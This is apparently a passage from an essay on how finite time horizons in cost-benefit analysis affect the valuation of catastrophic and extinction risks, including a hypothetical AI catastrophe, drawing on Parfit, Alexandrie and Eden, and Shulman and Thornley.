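The date of the estimate makes little difference if the catastrophe is near. A government planning in 2026 for a programme that starts in 2036 would count about 1.1 billion fewer people than if it made the estimate in 2036, out of roughly 20 billion. It causes more difficulty when the catastrophe is delayed. Suppose engineers are about to install an AI system that will behave well for two centuries, then have a 1% chance of killing everyone in 2230. Making it safe would cost $10 billion now, but $10 trillion by 2100, because the whole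 economy will depend on it by then.

In 2026, the youngest person inside the horizon would be 104 when the catastrophe came in 2230. Almost nobody counted in the estimate would die, so the government refuses to spend the $10 billion. In 2100, the horizon reaches births in 2200, and the estimate includes everyone who will be 30 or older in 2230, perhaps 5 billion people. At $1.5 million each, avoiding a 1% chance of losing them is worth $75 trillion. The government now pays the $10 trillion and wishes its predecessors had paid the $10 billion. Its predecessors could have predicted this, because nobody has learned anything new since.

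Fixing the cutoff permanently at 2126 would remove the inconsistency but create a sillier problem. By 2120 the government would count only six more years of births, and from 2127 on it would count none.

The National Academy of Public Administration recognised this weakness in the approach it recommended, a "rolling present" in which each generation looks after the next and reviews the decisions it has inherited. Its panel warned that this tends to overlook "time bombs", dangers that spare the next few generations and hit later ones. The approach works well if each generation can deal with problems as they get close, but badly if the easy solution is available only at the start, which is why the panel added its exception for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

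### Extinction and disasters with survivors

Counting the whole future is supposed to make extinction far worse than any other disaster. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference in badness between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only extinction prevents all later generations.

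A finite horizon reverses this ranking. Suppose the surviving 1%, about 83 million people, have three births a year for every 100 people and their population grows by 2% a year. About 800 million people would be born within a century, so the smaller war would leave about 0.9 billion more people than extinction, counting the survivors. If there were peace and births levelled off, there would be about 20 billion more people than after the smaller war. Over 200 years, these differences are about 7 billion and 25 billion, so the loss from the smaller war is still much larger than the further loss from extinction. Refuges that save a few thousand people would therefore look much less valuable on a 100-year horizon than on a view that counts everyone.

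Alexandrie and Eden argue that extinction may not be uniquely important even when the whole future counts. They imagine governments that care only about people alive today and have divided their budget so that the last dollar spent on each danger does equal good. A donor who cares about all generations should then look at what they call the long-term value ratio:

share of all present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

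For extinction, both shares are 100% and the ratio is 1. If a disaster kills half of humanity but the population later recovers, the long-run share is below 50% and the ratio is below 1, so preventing extinction is the better use of money. If the population never recovers, the ratio is 1 and extinction has no special priority. (Alexandrie's online summary accidentally swaps the effects of recovery and its opposite.)

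Recovery is less certain than Parfit's comparison suggests. Of Alexandrie and Eden's three fertility models, only the Malthusian one guarantees recovery, and it fits modern fertility badly. If social norms fix family size, the population never makes up the loss. In their version of the Barro-Becker model, any loss of more than about 13% of the population grows even larger in percentage terms in the long run, because a shortage of workers raises wages and parents then give up more income when they spend time on children. In the same model, a war that destroyed half of the world's capital along with half of its people would not change wages, so family sizes would stay the same.

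A shorter horizon strengthens their challenge because it allows less time for recovery. Suppose half of humanity dies and births also fall by half, then return steadily to normal over a century. If births would otherwise have stayed level, the ratio is 0.70 on a 100-year horizon and 0.46 on a 200-year one, and it approaches zero as the horizon grows.

The framework's weak point is its assumption about how governments spend money. Shulman and Thornley estimated annual spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million when they wrote, far less than they think the lives of present people justify. If governments have neglected some dangers and overspent on others, a donor can't choose where to give from the ratio alone, and a neglected extinction risk could still be the best choice. But the argument does show that anyone who appeals to the size of the future also has to explain why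 the survivors of a smaller disaster would rebuild.

### The horizon as a lower bound

An analyst who counts 100 years of births can avoid the year-101 objection by presenting the total as a minimum for what is at stake, which doesn't imply that later people count for nothing. If a safety programme passes the break-even test on a 100-year horizon, it also passes for anyone who counts more people, provided that later lives are good on the whole and the programme doesn't make them worse.

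On this reading, a programme that passes is worth funding, but one that fails may be too. For someone who puts the extinction risk at 0.2%, the $12 trillion programme fails when 100 years of births are counted, because its break-even probability is then 0.39%. It would pass if the whole future counted, births levelled off and later centuries each carried a 20% risk, because the break-even probability would then be 0.12%.

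Calling the estimate a lower bound also does not explain why it should cover 100 years. The present-generation baseline is a lower bound too, and Shulman and Thornley use it because even people who see no loss when someone is never born can accept it. Adding a century of births is useful only if the programme is not worth its cost on that baseline and the audience agrees that those births matter.

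For the decision to build advanced AI, an analyst can't call an estimate that stops at 100 years cautious until she knows the alternative to building now. If the alternative is never building it, counting another century of births can raise the highest acceptable risk, so the estimate may be too strict without them. If the alternative is building it ten years from now, counting those births lowers the highest acceptable risk, so leaving them out may make the estimate too lenient.
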